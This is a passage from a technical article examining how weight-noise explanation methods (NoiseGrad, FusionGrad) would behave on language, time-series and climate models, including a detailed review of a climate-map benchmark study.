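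Gal and Ghahramani's large LSTM reached a test perplexity of 73.4 on the Penn Treebank when they averaged its predictions over 1,000 masks, compared with 78.4 for the earlier scheme. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) A recurrent network can therefore tolerate shared noise, but the result is weak evidence about NoiseGrad. Gal and Ghahramani trained their networks with the noise, whereas NoiseGrad adds it after training. Their masks also remove contributions, while a Gaussian factor above 1 enlarges them at every step. Removing contributions can make an LSTM lose stored memory, which *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) tries to prevent.

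Gal and Ghahramani also found that two ways of writing the same LSTM gave different results. One has a separate weight matrix for each gate, and the other has a single large matrix, so one mask affects all the gates. The perplexities were 73.4 and 74.1, respectively. NoiseGrad avoids this particular difference because it gives every individual weight its own factor in either version.

Software that alters the stored weights before running the network produces shared noise automatically. When explaining a recurrent model this way, it is worth checking how the scores change with distance in time, since an average that rises steadily towards the oldest inputs may come from the noise. The accuracy-based rule for the noise level only partly protects against this, because a model that relies mostly on recent inputs may keep nearly the same accuracy while the gradients for distant inputs are badly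 inflated.

### Normalization and attention

In a transformer, a path from an input token to the output passes through each layer once, however far apart the tokens are. Long texts therefore don't compound weight noise as they do in recurrent networks, unless the model applies the same layer repeatedly. This argument is only approximate, because weight noise also changes the attention weights, the normalization factors and the slopes of the activation functions.

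Normalization layers rescale each token's vector to a standard size. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) derives that, with normalization around the attention layer, multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant doesn't change the layer's sensitivity. But NoiseGrad multiplies each weight by a different factor, which also changes the direction of the output vector, and normalization can't undo that change. If the terms in each output have random signs, noise of 0.2 adds an error of about 0.2 times the signal, which turns the vector by about 11 degrees. Over 40 such layers, the accumulated error would be almost twice as large as the signal, although the shortcut connections in real transformers reduce it. Normalization may even make the model less stable for some inputs, since *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) finds that it can substantially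 increase a transformer's sensitivity.

The normalization layers have one gain weight per dimension. Some models store the gain, and others store its difference from 1. Multiplicative noise changes a stored gain of 1.05 by about 0.2 but a stored difference of 0.05 by only 0.01, even though the two models compute the same function.

Noise can change attention abruptly. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating and normalizing them, so only the differences between scores matter. If two tokens have scores of 12 and 9, the first gets 95 percent of the attention. If independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 percent is applied to each score, the second token scores higher than the first in about 2 percent of the noisy networks. At 20 percent, this rises to 16 percent. Averaging explanations over these networks gives the second token credit for a role it does not have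 in the trained model.

Two studies support this, though neither added noise to weights. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) analyses an attention layer with random weights, in which each token attends to just one other. The noisy output stays related to the clean one only if the token still attends to the same target. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) randomly changed the lengths of the vectors inside attention layers and examined heads that gave at least 95 percent of their attention to one token. One percent of these heads switched to a different token at a noise level of 11 percent in the baseline model, and at 7.5 and 5.5 percent in two variants.

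Text generation adds another discontinuity. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) studies analog chips, whose imprecision acts as noise on the weights, and describes how one wrong token early in a text leads to further errors. NoiseGrad can avoid this by keeping the text that the original model produced and having every noisy network score those same tokens, just as SmoothGrad keeps the original target class.

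### Noise on the embedding matrix

NoiseGrad also perturbs a text model's embedding matrix, since the matrix consists of weights. For word $v$, the model receives $e_{vj}\,\eta_{vj}$ instead of $e_{vj}$, which amounts to input noise. This noise differs from SmoothGrad's in two ways. First, it is proportional to each number in the embedding, with a size of 0.2 times the signal at $\sigma_{NG} = 0.2$, whereas the image rule for SmoothGrad would give BERT noise of about 1.2 times the signal. Second, all occurrences of a word in the text get the same noise.

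Gal and Ghahramani found the same effect when they applied dropout to embeddings. Their method drops all occurrences of a word together, so it could turn "the dog and the cat" into "— dog and — cat", but never into "— dog and the cat". Sharing noise this way can be an advantage for explanations. If a model predicts a name by finding its earlier occurrence in the text, shared noise keeps the two occurrences identical, while SmoothGrad's independent noise makes them differ.

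Sharing also saves computation, because only the words in the text need noise. For a 20-token text in BERT, that means at most 15,360 random factors instead of about 23.4 million. The saving is not available for every model, however. Many language models have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix again to score the possible next words. With $h$ for the final hidden vector, the noisy score of word $v$ is

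$$z_v = \sum_j h_j\, e_{vj}\,\eta_{vj}$$

The noise now changes the score of every word in the vocabulary, including words that do not occur in the text. One noisy network may score "is" higher than "are" and another the reverse, even though both compute the same $h$. When the explanation is for one word's logit, this adds only random error to the average, because the noise factors have mean 1. An explanation for a probability also depends on the noise in all the other words' scores.

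Tying also means that a weight is again used twice. When a model predicts a word that already occurs in the text, gradient times embedding can include the product of the word's embedding with itself. If both copies are noisy, the average of this product is too high by a factor of $1 + \sigma_{NG}^2$, or 4 percent at $\sigma_{NG} = 0.2$. The error is small, but exempting the embedding matrix from the noise avoids it. This also gives a cleaner comparison with SmoothGrad and prevents FusionGrad from adding noise to the embeddings twice.

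### How much weight noise language models tolerate

The most detailed measurements by layer come from *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), which compares a damaged model's errors with those of 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke. The model, LLaVA 1.6, combines an image encoder with a 40-layer language model of 13 billion weights. The researchers asked it to name 175 pictured objects in one word each. Like NoiseGrad, they used multiplicative Gaussian noise, but they applied it to one layer at a time and to between 10 and 100 percent of that layer's units. The noise covered the attention, feedforward and normalization weights. With 50 random seeds for each setting, they collected about 37 million answers.

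The damage depended strongly on which layer had the noise. Averaged over all noise settings, the model identified about 25 percent of the objects correctly when the noise was in one of the first six layers, and about 80 percent when it was in the last layer. Yang and colleagues explain that errors in an early layer disturb more of the computation that follows.

Yang and colleagues used noise with standard deviations from 1.1 to 2.0, far above the levels used for explanations. In the digit experiment by Bykov and colleagues, the 5 percent rule led to values of about 0.2 to 0.4. Noise reverses the sign of 18 percent of the affected weights at 1.1 and 31 percent at 2.0, but almost none at 0.2. Even so, the mildest setting, with noise of 1.1 on a tenth of one layer's units, reduced accuracy by only 5 to 10 percentage points. NoiseGrad disturbs all layers at once, so these figures do not directly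 predict its effect.

Damage to several layers can be much worse than the single-layer results suggest. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) replaced the weights of a 30-layer model with close approximations. Replacing one layer raised the perplexity by 16 percent, to 26.2. Replacing nine raised it above 100,000, whereas a compounding increase of 16 percent per layer would have brought it to only about 86. The paper attributes this to the sensitivity of attention. The approximation errors are systematic, however, and may add up in a way that independent noise doesn't.

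*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models by distorting their weights at random while keeping the weights in the same order. Distorting only two blocks of layers raised the perplexity of all three by a factor of more than 100,000. Restoring the weights' original mean and variance made the collapse later and milder. NoiseGrad is closer to this corrected version, since it leaves each weight's average unchanged and, at a noise standard deviation of 0.2, raises the mean square by only 4 percent.

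A noise level that suits one model may not suit another, even if the two have the same architecture. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added Gaussian noise to models at different stages of pretraining. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer.

### Different noise for different layers

Bykov and colleagues used one noise level for the whole network and suggested layer-specific levels for future work. In a language model, a single level would have to be low enough for the most sensitive layers, so it might hardly affect the others.

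Sensitivity to noise also varies within a layer. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) added noise to activations at two places in every layer. The loss grew roughly with the square of the noise level at the input to the last feedforward matrix, and almost in proportion to the noise level at the input to the attention output matrix.

One possible rule is to let every layer cause the same share of the damage. Add trial noise $\sigma_0$ to layer $l$ alone and call the rise in loss $r_l$. If the rise grows with the square of the noise, and the effects of $L$ layers add up to an allowed total $B$, then

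$$\sigma_l = \sigma_0\sqrt{\frac{B}{L\,r_l}}$$

If a model has 40 layers and its loss may rise by 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), each layer may add 0.01 nats. An early layer that adds 0.09 nats at a noise level of 0.2 would have its noise level lowered to 0.067, and a late layer that adds 0.01 nats would keep 0.2. The results above suggest that damage to several layers doesn't simply add up, so one would then have to measure the total rise and lower all the noise levels together if it is too high. This is a derived rule, not a published one, and there is no evidence yet that equal shares give better explanations.

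### Noise levels without class accuracy

The 5 percent rule also applies directly to text classifiers. A sentiment classifier with two equally frequent classes and an accuracy of 0.92 is 0.42 above chance, and 5 percent of that is 0.021, so the right noise level would lower the accuracy to 0.899. With unequal classes, one would average the accuracy over the classes, because a model that always chose the more common class could otherwise score above chance.

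On a modest test set of 1,000 reviews, an accuracy of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.009. The drop is only a little more than twice that, so the original and noisy networks should classify the same reviews. The average can also hide large drops in a few networks. If 95 noisy networks lose nothing and 5 fall to chance, the average drop is the required 5 percent, but none of the networks has the intended moderate disturbance. Because attention can switch abruptly, one should also check the spread of accuracies.

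For other models, one can replace accuracy with an error measure $\mathcal L$ and chance with a reference:

$$D(\sigma) = \frac{\mathcal L(\sigma) - \mathcal L(0)}{\mathcal L_{\text{ref}} - \mathcal L(0)}$$

The extensions that follow are also derivations. Bykov and colleagues applied weight noise to a toy regression problem, but only to compare uncertainty estimates. They set the noise so that the methods had a similar test loss.

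Consider a language model with a loss of 3 nats per token and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Uniform guessing has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats, so the gap is 7.8 nats and 5 percent of it is 0.39 nats. Raising the loss by that amount would increase the perplexity from about 20 to 30 and cut the typical probability of the correct token by a third, which is much worse than losing two points of sentiment accuracy. Uniform guessing is a poor reference because it ignores how common each word is. If a model that used only word frequencies had a loss of 7 nats, using it as the reference would reduce the allowed rise to 0.2 nats, and the perplexity would reach only 24.5.

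As the noise grows, a model can become worse than uniform guessing, because a damaged model can be confidently wrong. *Anatomical Heterogeneity* reports a perplexity above 100,000, while uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens would give 50,000. To explain why a model chose "is" over "are", it is simpler to count only how often the noisy networks choose correctly between the two. The accuracy rule then applies again, with chance at one half.

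Forecasting errors have no upper limit at all. For a linear forecast $\sum_j w_j x_j$, weight noise adds

$$\sigma_{NG}^2\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

to the mean squared error, and this grows forever. The user therefore has to choose a reference forecast. Suppose a model of electricity demand has an average error of 2.0 gigawatts. Repeating the value from the same hour last week has an error of 3.0, and always predicting the long-run average has an error of 8.0. Five percent of the gap allows an error of 2.05 with the first reference and 2.30 with the second. If the error rises with the square of the noise level, the second choice permits 2.4 times as much noise. A model that does no better than its reference has no gap, and the rule gives no answer.

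The 5 percent figure also has no empirical support outside image classification. A cautious user would compute explanations at several noise levels and report whether the ranking of the inputs changes.

### Backward passes and weight copies

With the recommended ten noisy networks and ten noisy inputs for each, FusionGrad needs 100 forward and backward passes to explain one output. Explaining each token of a 500-token answer separately takes 50,000 backward passes, while explaining the answer's total log-probability takes 100 but gives a single map for the whole text.

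Storing the noisy weights also takes memory. Each noisy copy of a model with 13 billion weights needs 13 billion random factors and takes 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so ten copies take 260 gigabytes. To avoid storing all ten at once, a program can process one copy at a time, running the ten noisy inputs as a batch. It can also generate the noise for one layer at a time from a stored random seed and regenerate the same noise in the backward pass. For a 40-layer model, the extra weights then take about 0.65 gigabytes.

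Bykov and colleagues timed both methods on a ResNet-18 with 100 samples. On a GPU, NoiseGrad was about 7.5 times slower than SmoothGrad with gradient saliency and twice as slow with Integrated Gradients, which takes longer to compute. On a CPU, the two methods took about the same time. A transformer applies nearly all its weights to every token, so for long texts the forward and backward passes should take most of the time and drawing the noise a smaller share.

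Let $E$ be the cost of one explanation, $F$ the cost of drawing and applying one random number, $P$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of input values. For $M$ noisy networks with $N$ noisy inputs each, the total is

$$MN\,(E + DF) + M\,PF$$

The cost estimate in the *NoiseGrad* appendix is $N(E+(D+P)F)$, which counts only $N$ explanations. It describes a different procedure, in which every noisy input has its own noisy network. This alternative has the same average as FusionGrad and may be the cheaper choice. Write $V_W$ for the variance that comes from the choice of network, after averaging over the input noise, and $V_r$ for the remaining variance. If FusionGrad draws new input noise for each network, the variances of the two averages are

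$$\frac{V_W}{M} + \frac{V_r}{MN} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{V_W + V_r}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of pairs. With 25 pairs, the second average is at least as precise as the ten-by-ten design whenever $V_W$ is at least half of $V_r$. It needs a quarter of the backward passes but 25 weight copies instead of ten.

Adding noise only to the upper layers reduces computation more. For example, NoiseGrad might use 25 noisy networks with noise in the last 10 of 40 layers. The lower 30 layers are the same in every network, so they need only one forward pass. Backpropagation through these fixed layers is linear, so the program can average the 25 gradients where the noisy layers begin and propagate the average down to the input in one backward pass. This takes the equivalent of 280 layer passes instead of 1,000. It works for signed averages, but not if the method takes norms or absolute values before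 averaging. Because the lower layers get no noise, the resulting explanation also differs from that of full NoiseGrad.

Another shortcut, based on Gal and Ghahramani's masks, is to draw one random factor per unit instead of one per weight. In a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, this reduces the number of factors from 26 million to 5,120. The program can multiply each unit's activation by its factor and leave the stored weights unchanged. If each unit keeps the same factor for every token, the result still corresponds to a single noisy network. The path argument also still applies, because a path passes through each unit only once. But all the weights leaving a unit are now scaled by the same factor, so the user would have to choose a new noise level.

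A program can reuse the same noisy networks to explain many predictions. To explain 1,000 reviews, it can prepare the first noisy network, run every review through it, and then move on to the next. FusionGrad would then need ten weight copies instead of 10,000. But the sampling errors are no longer independent between reviews, so a word that scores too high in one explanation may also score too high in many others.

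## Weight-noise explanations tested beyond photographs

There seems to be no published test of NoiseGrad or FusionGrad on text or time-series models. The closest direct test uses climate data. In *Finding the right XAI method* (2023; XAI stands for explainable AI), Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues explained networks that assign temperature maps to decades. A revised version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems* in 2024. Two of the researchers, Anna Hedström and Marina Höhne, had also worked on NoiseGrad. In most respects, averaging over noise did not clearly improve on the plain gradient.

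### Dating a temperature map

The data come from a climate model that simulated the years 1920 to 2080 forty times, with the same external influences on the climate but different starting conditions in the atmosphere. Each simulated year gives one world map of average air temperature with 144 by 95 values. Bommer and colleagues standardized the temperatures at each location by subtracting their mean over the whole period and dividing by their standard deviation. A network then classified each map by decade.

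The study therefore classifies maps rather than time series, and time appears only in the label. It cannot show whether weight noise compounds in a recurrent network, or whether input noise distorts the changes between successive readings. It does test the methods on physical measurements, which have no fixed range and no object standing out from a background.

Bommer and colleagues used a fully connected network, which received the map as a flat list of 13,680 numbers, and a small convolutional network with one convolutional layer, one pooling layer and about three times as many weights. Over 50 training runs, their accuracies were 67 ± 4 and 71 ± 2 percent, respectively, and their typical errors in the predicted year were 5.1 and 4.5 years.

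Bommer and colleagues applied SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad to the plain gradient, keeping its sign. They mostly used settings from the literature, but adjusted the input noise of SmoothGrad and FusionGrad to the variation in the climate data. They also included the explanation without noise in each average, which makes little difference when there are many noisy copies.

The 5 percent rule for weight noise is very strict on this task, because a map from 2029 that the network dates to 2030 counts as an error. If a perfect classifier's predicted dates were spread evenly over each decade, shifting them all by half a year would put about 5 percent of the maps in the wrong decade, which is all the rule allows. The object classes used for photographs usually don't divide up a continuous scale in this way.

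### Scoring against a random map

The study scores explanations on robustness, faithfulness, complexity, localization and randomization, with two measures for each. The published version converts every result to a skill score, a device that weather forecasters use to compare a forecast with a simple reference. With $q$ for a method's result and $q_r$ for the result of a random map, the skill is

$$S = 1 - \frac{q}{q_r} \;\text{ if the ideal result is 0}, \qquad S = \frac{q-q_r}{1-q_r} \;\text{ if the ideal result is 1}$$

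A perfect explanation scores 1, one no better than a random map scores 0, and one worse than a random map scores below 0. Bommer and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 explanations drawn at random from those of correct predictions.

The robustness test disturbs the temperature map slightly and measures how much the explanation changes. The reference is easy to beat because the test draws a new random explanation map for every disturbed input. A skill of 0.85 means only that the explanation changed 15 percent as much as unrelated random maps would.

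### Robustness

On the fully connected network, every method had a robustness skill between 0.85 and 0.93, and neither SmoothGrad nor NoiseGrad significantly improved on the plain gradient. NoiseGrad had made explanations more than three times as stable on the digits pasted onto photographs. A threefold gain on the fully connected network would have raised even a skill of 0.85 to 0.95, higher than any method scored.

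In the convolutional network, SmoothGrad and FusionGrad improved robustness, while NoiseGrad reduced it. One possible reason is that relatively few weights feed each unit in the first layer. If all the weights and inputs are equal, weight noise of 0.2 changes a sum over a 6-by-6 window by about 3.3 percent, but a sum over all 13,680 values by only 0.17 percent. Units in the convolutional network may therefore switch on and off more often from one noisy copy to the next, which would leave more random error in the average.

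The 2023 preprint reported a very different result for the fully connected network. The table gives its scores on a scale where 1 is best. The last column measures how much disturbing the network's weights changes the explanation.

| Explanation | Robustness | Faithfulness (masking top cells) | Faithfulness (correlation) | Sparseness | Response to changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.492 | 0.003 |
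| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.768 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.749 | 0.52 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.821 | 0.60 |
| FusionGrad | 0.059 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.770 | 0.40 |
| Gradient times input | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.968 | 0.010 |

On climate data, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad explanations are almost as unstable as random maps. Bommer and colleagues attributed this to the climate's large natural variability, which makes the network uncertain and so more sensitive to any further disturbance.

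The underlying measurements of NoiseGrad must have changed between the preprint and the published version, along with the scale. The preprint's robustness scores are inversely proportional to instability, so comparing them with the random map's score gives approximate skill scores. The plain gradient then gets $1 - 0.035/0.45 \approx 0.92$, which agrees with the published range, but NoiseGrad gets only about 0.42, far below the published minimum of 0.85.

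As with temporal saliency rescaling, drawing new noise for every map may have added sampling error to the comparison. One of the study's two robustness measures also divides the change in the explanation by the size of the disturbance, so a tiny disturbance can make a small sampling error look like a large instability. New noise alone may not explain the preprint's result, because SmoothGrad also draws random noise and scored nearly as well as the plain gradient.

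### Faithfulness

The study measures faithfulness with two tests. The first masks the top-ranked cells of the map in steps of 1 percent, up to half of the map, and counts how often the predicted decade stays the same. The second is the correlation test from the digit experiment, with masked cells instead of blackened pixels.

In the published version, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation did best, with skill scores up to 0.6. The plain gradient and its three noisy versions scored lower, with negative skill in the correlation test. Noise did not significantly improve the gradient's faithfulness on either network.

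The gap between these groups arises mostly because deletion tests favor explanations that multiply by the input. The plain gradient leaves out the input, which changes sign as the climate warms. Nearly all locations are colder than their long-term average in a 1920s map and warmer in a 2070s map. If the test sets masked cells to zero, the summed gradients would tend to correlate negatively with the fall in output for the early map and positively for the late one, even if every gradient were correct. Bommer and colleagues also attribute the negative scores to the difference between the original and masking values.

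They also point out that multiplying by the input gives a score of zero to a location with exactly average temperature, just as it does to a black pixel in an image.

Comparing the gradient with and without noise is more informative, since neither version includes the factor. In the preprint's correlation test, the score falls from 0.77 for the plain gradient to 0.67 with input noise, 0.51 with weight noise and 0.35 with both. In the masking test, all four are within 0.05 of each other and only slightly better than a random map. The published results also show no benefit, so this finding is more secure than the one on robustness. The study did not apply the noise to gradient times input, so it does not show whether averaging helps an explanation that suits the tests.

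### Sparse maps and the North Atlantic

NoiseGrad slightly improved sparseness here in both versions of the study, although it had reduced sparseness on the digits. This may be because the digit experiment averaged the gradients' absolute values, so fluctuations added a little to every pixel instead of cancelling. Gradient times input and most related methods were still sparser than any of the noisy gradients.

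To test localization, Bommer and colleagues chose a North Atlantic region covering about 4 percent of the map. It contains a patch of cooling, a recognized feature of climate change. FusionGrad located the region best on the convolutional network, but no method had a skill above 0.33 in the comparison of the two networks. The researchers suspect they chose the wrong region or size. The cooling patch is only one of many clues a network can use to date a map, including warming elsewhere, whereas the digits are the only evidence for the correct class.

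In the first example from the study's experiments, two established explanation methods gave parts of the North Atlantic opposite signs on a map from 2068. A climate scientist could conclude from one method that the cooling patch supported the network's prediction, and from the other that it counted against it.

### Changing the weights to test an explanation

Weight noise, which NoiseGrad uses to compute explanations, can also be used to test them, in a version of the parameter-randomization check. Bommer and colleagues disturbed a network's weights and correlated the explanations from before and after, with a low correlation being the better result.

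The gradient and its noisy versions did best in this test. Skill scores across all methods ranged from 0.58 to 0.99, which correspond to correlations of 0.42 and 0.01 because the reference is an unchanging map with a correlation of 1. The best methods' correlations are already so close to zero that weight noise can hardly improve the result. NoiseGrad's slightly higher score in the preprint (0.60 against 0.53 for the plain gradient) therefore matters little in practice.

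A second test compares the explanation of the predicted decade with that of a decade the network did not predict. The two should differ. All methods did poorly, with skill scores between 0.1 and 0.58, because the classes are stretches of one continuous trend and neighbouring decades share much of their evidence. FusionGrad did clearly better than the plain gradient. The preprint's explanation is that noisy weights smooth the decision boundaries and bring out the differences between classes.

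The advantage could also come from sampling error. If each decade's explanation uses new noise, the two maps differ partly at random, and any difference counts as a success in this test. In the preprint, FusionGrad had the best score in this test and the lowest robustness of any real explanation, as one would expect from a map with a large random part. Explaining both decades with the same noisy networks and inputs would distinguish the two possibilities.

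### Why the noise did not help

Bommer and colleagues suggest that noise can change the predicted decade and so reduce the evidence for the correct decade in the averaged explanation. SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad explain the original class in every noisy copy, but a strongly disturbed map may contain little evidence for that class.

Two other explanations fit the result. First, there may have been little speckle to remove, because gradients become more like white noise as a network gets deeper and the convolutional network in this study has only one convolutional layer. Second, the plain gradient may already come from near a decision boundary, which is where Bykov and colleagues think noise helps by collecting gradients. No map is more than about five years from the border of its decade, and the network's typical error is roughly that large. The study did not vary the depth of the networks or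 the width of the classes, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The same networks could have provided a test closer to forecasting. They also predict a year, by weighting the middle year $\bar Y_i$ of each decade with the probability $p_i$ of that decade:

$$\hat y = \sum_i p_i\,\bar Y_i, \qquad \nabla \hat y = \sum_i \bar Y_i\,\nabla p_i$$

If the network gives the 2030s and the 2040s a probability of one half each, the predicted year is 2040. If slight warming at one location then moves 0.01 of the probability to the 2040s, the predicted year rises by 0.1. That location has a negative gradient for the class "2030s" and a positive one for the year. Explaining the predicted year would therefore show directly which changes to a map move its predicted date later. Bommer and colleagues explained the decade classes and used the predicted year only to measure performance.

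A later paper linked to the group, *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections* (2025), is about forecasting European winter weather several weeks ahead. Its code is in Philine Bommer's public repository. The paper describes explainability as a critical need for future research.

### Averaging over other networks

NoiseGrad is based partly on the idea that different networks solve the same task in different ways. According to Bykov and colleagues, combining the networks' explanations gives a broader view of the features that matter. The most direct way to do this is to train several networks from different random starting points and average their explanations.

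This average can differ from NoiseGrad's. A model that monitors hospital patients might receive the same pulse reading from two sensors. One trained network might give the sensors weights of 1 and 0, while another gives them 0 and 1 and makes the same predictions. Averaging over many such networks gives each sensor 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Applying NoiseGrad to the first network gives 1 and 0, because multiplying a weight of zero by noise leaves it at zero.

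The average over separately trained networks is useful for understanding the data because it shows that either sensor would do, and the large spread indicates that the choice between them was arbitrary. But someone who wants to know why the first network raised an alarm needs NoiseGrad's explanation, because that network will fail if the first sensor does, regardless of the average. NoiseGrad's small multiplicative noise explores only one network's strategy, so it provides less of the broader view than its Bayesian motivation implies.

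Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one, which is usually infeasible for a large language model. Dropout can vary a text model with less computation. The user leaves dropout on while computing explanations, and each random mask gives a slightly different network.

Removing units can uncover redundant evidence that small weight noise misses. Suppose a classifier measures how negative a film review is by

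$$f = \min(1,\; 0.7\,x_{\text{dull}} + 0.7\,x_{\text{tedious}})$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the word is present. With both words in the review, the sum is 1.4 and the output is stuck at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero for both. At a weight-noise level of 0.2, the sum falls below 1 in only about 2 percent of the noisy networks, and NoiseGrad gives each word a score of about 0.01. Now let dropout remove each word's contribution with a probability of 0.2 and, as is usual, multiply the surviving contributions by 1.25. When one word's contribution is missing, the sum is 0.875 and the other word has a gradient of 0.875. This happens to each word in 16 percent of the masks, so the average score is 0.14.

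The example shows what dropout averages can detect, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful in general. The score of 0.14 describes how the network behaves with parts missing. A model may behave erratically in that condition unless it learned to cope with missing parts by training with dropout.

### Sampling weights to study a component

Averages over noisy networks can also answer questions that do not concern a single prediction. Bykov and colleagues used NoiseGrad for activation maximization, which searches for an input that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. If $g(x, W)$ is the unit's response to input $x$ in a network with weights $W$, the method looks for

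$$\arg\max_{x}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g(x, W_i)$$

over $M$ noisy copies of the network. In their image experiments, the resulting pictures were more vivid and easier to interpret than those from the original network alone.

For time series, the same search would produce a typical curve that activates the unit, such as a sudden drop in pressure. For text, it would produce embeddings that match no token, so one would still have to find real words near them.

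Susceptibilities use nearby networks in yet another way. They measure how the average behaviour of a component, for example one attention head in a language model, would respond to a small change in the training data. The method samples weights $W$ near the trained ones, with more probability for weights that have a low loss $\mathcal L$:

$$p(W) \propto e^{-\gamma \mathcal L(W)}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how closely the samples follow the data. Let $\phi(W)$ be some measurement of the attention head. If a small share $h$ of the data now comes from a new source, such as computer code, with loss $\mathcal L'$, the average measurement changes at the rate

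$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb E[\phi]\,\Big|_{h=0} = -\gamma\,\operatorname{cov}\big(\phi,\; \mathcal L' - \mathcal L\big)$$

The sampled networks that do comparatively well on code become more probable, so the average moves towards their values of $\phi$. One can therefore estimate the effect of new training data from the existing samples, without retraining the model.

NoiseGrad's noise is not suitable for calculating susceptibilities. It gives every weight the same relative noise, whether or not the loss depends on that weight, while sampling by loss lets unimportant weights vary widely and keeps important ones nearly fixed. Susceptibilities and attributions also measure different things. A susceptibility might show that an attention head is closely tied to the patterns in computer code. An attribution has to show how much each word in "companies wanting to expand in Europe" mattered to the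 prediction "are", which a head's susceptibility to a change in the data does not measure.
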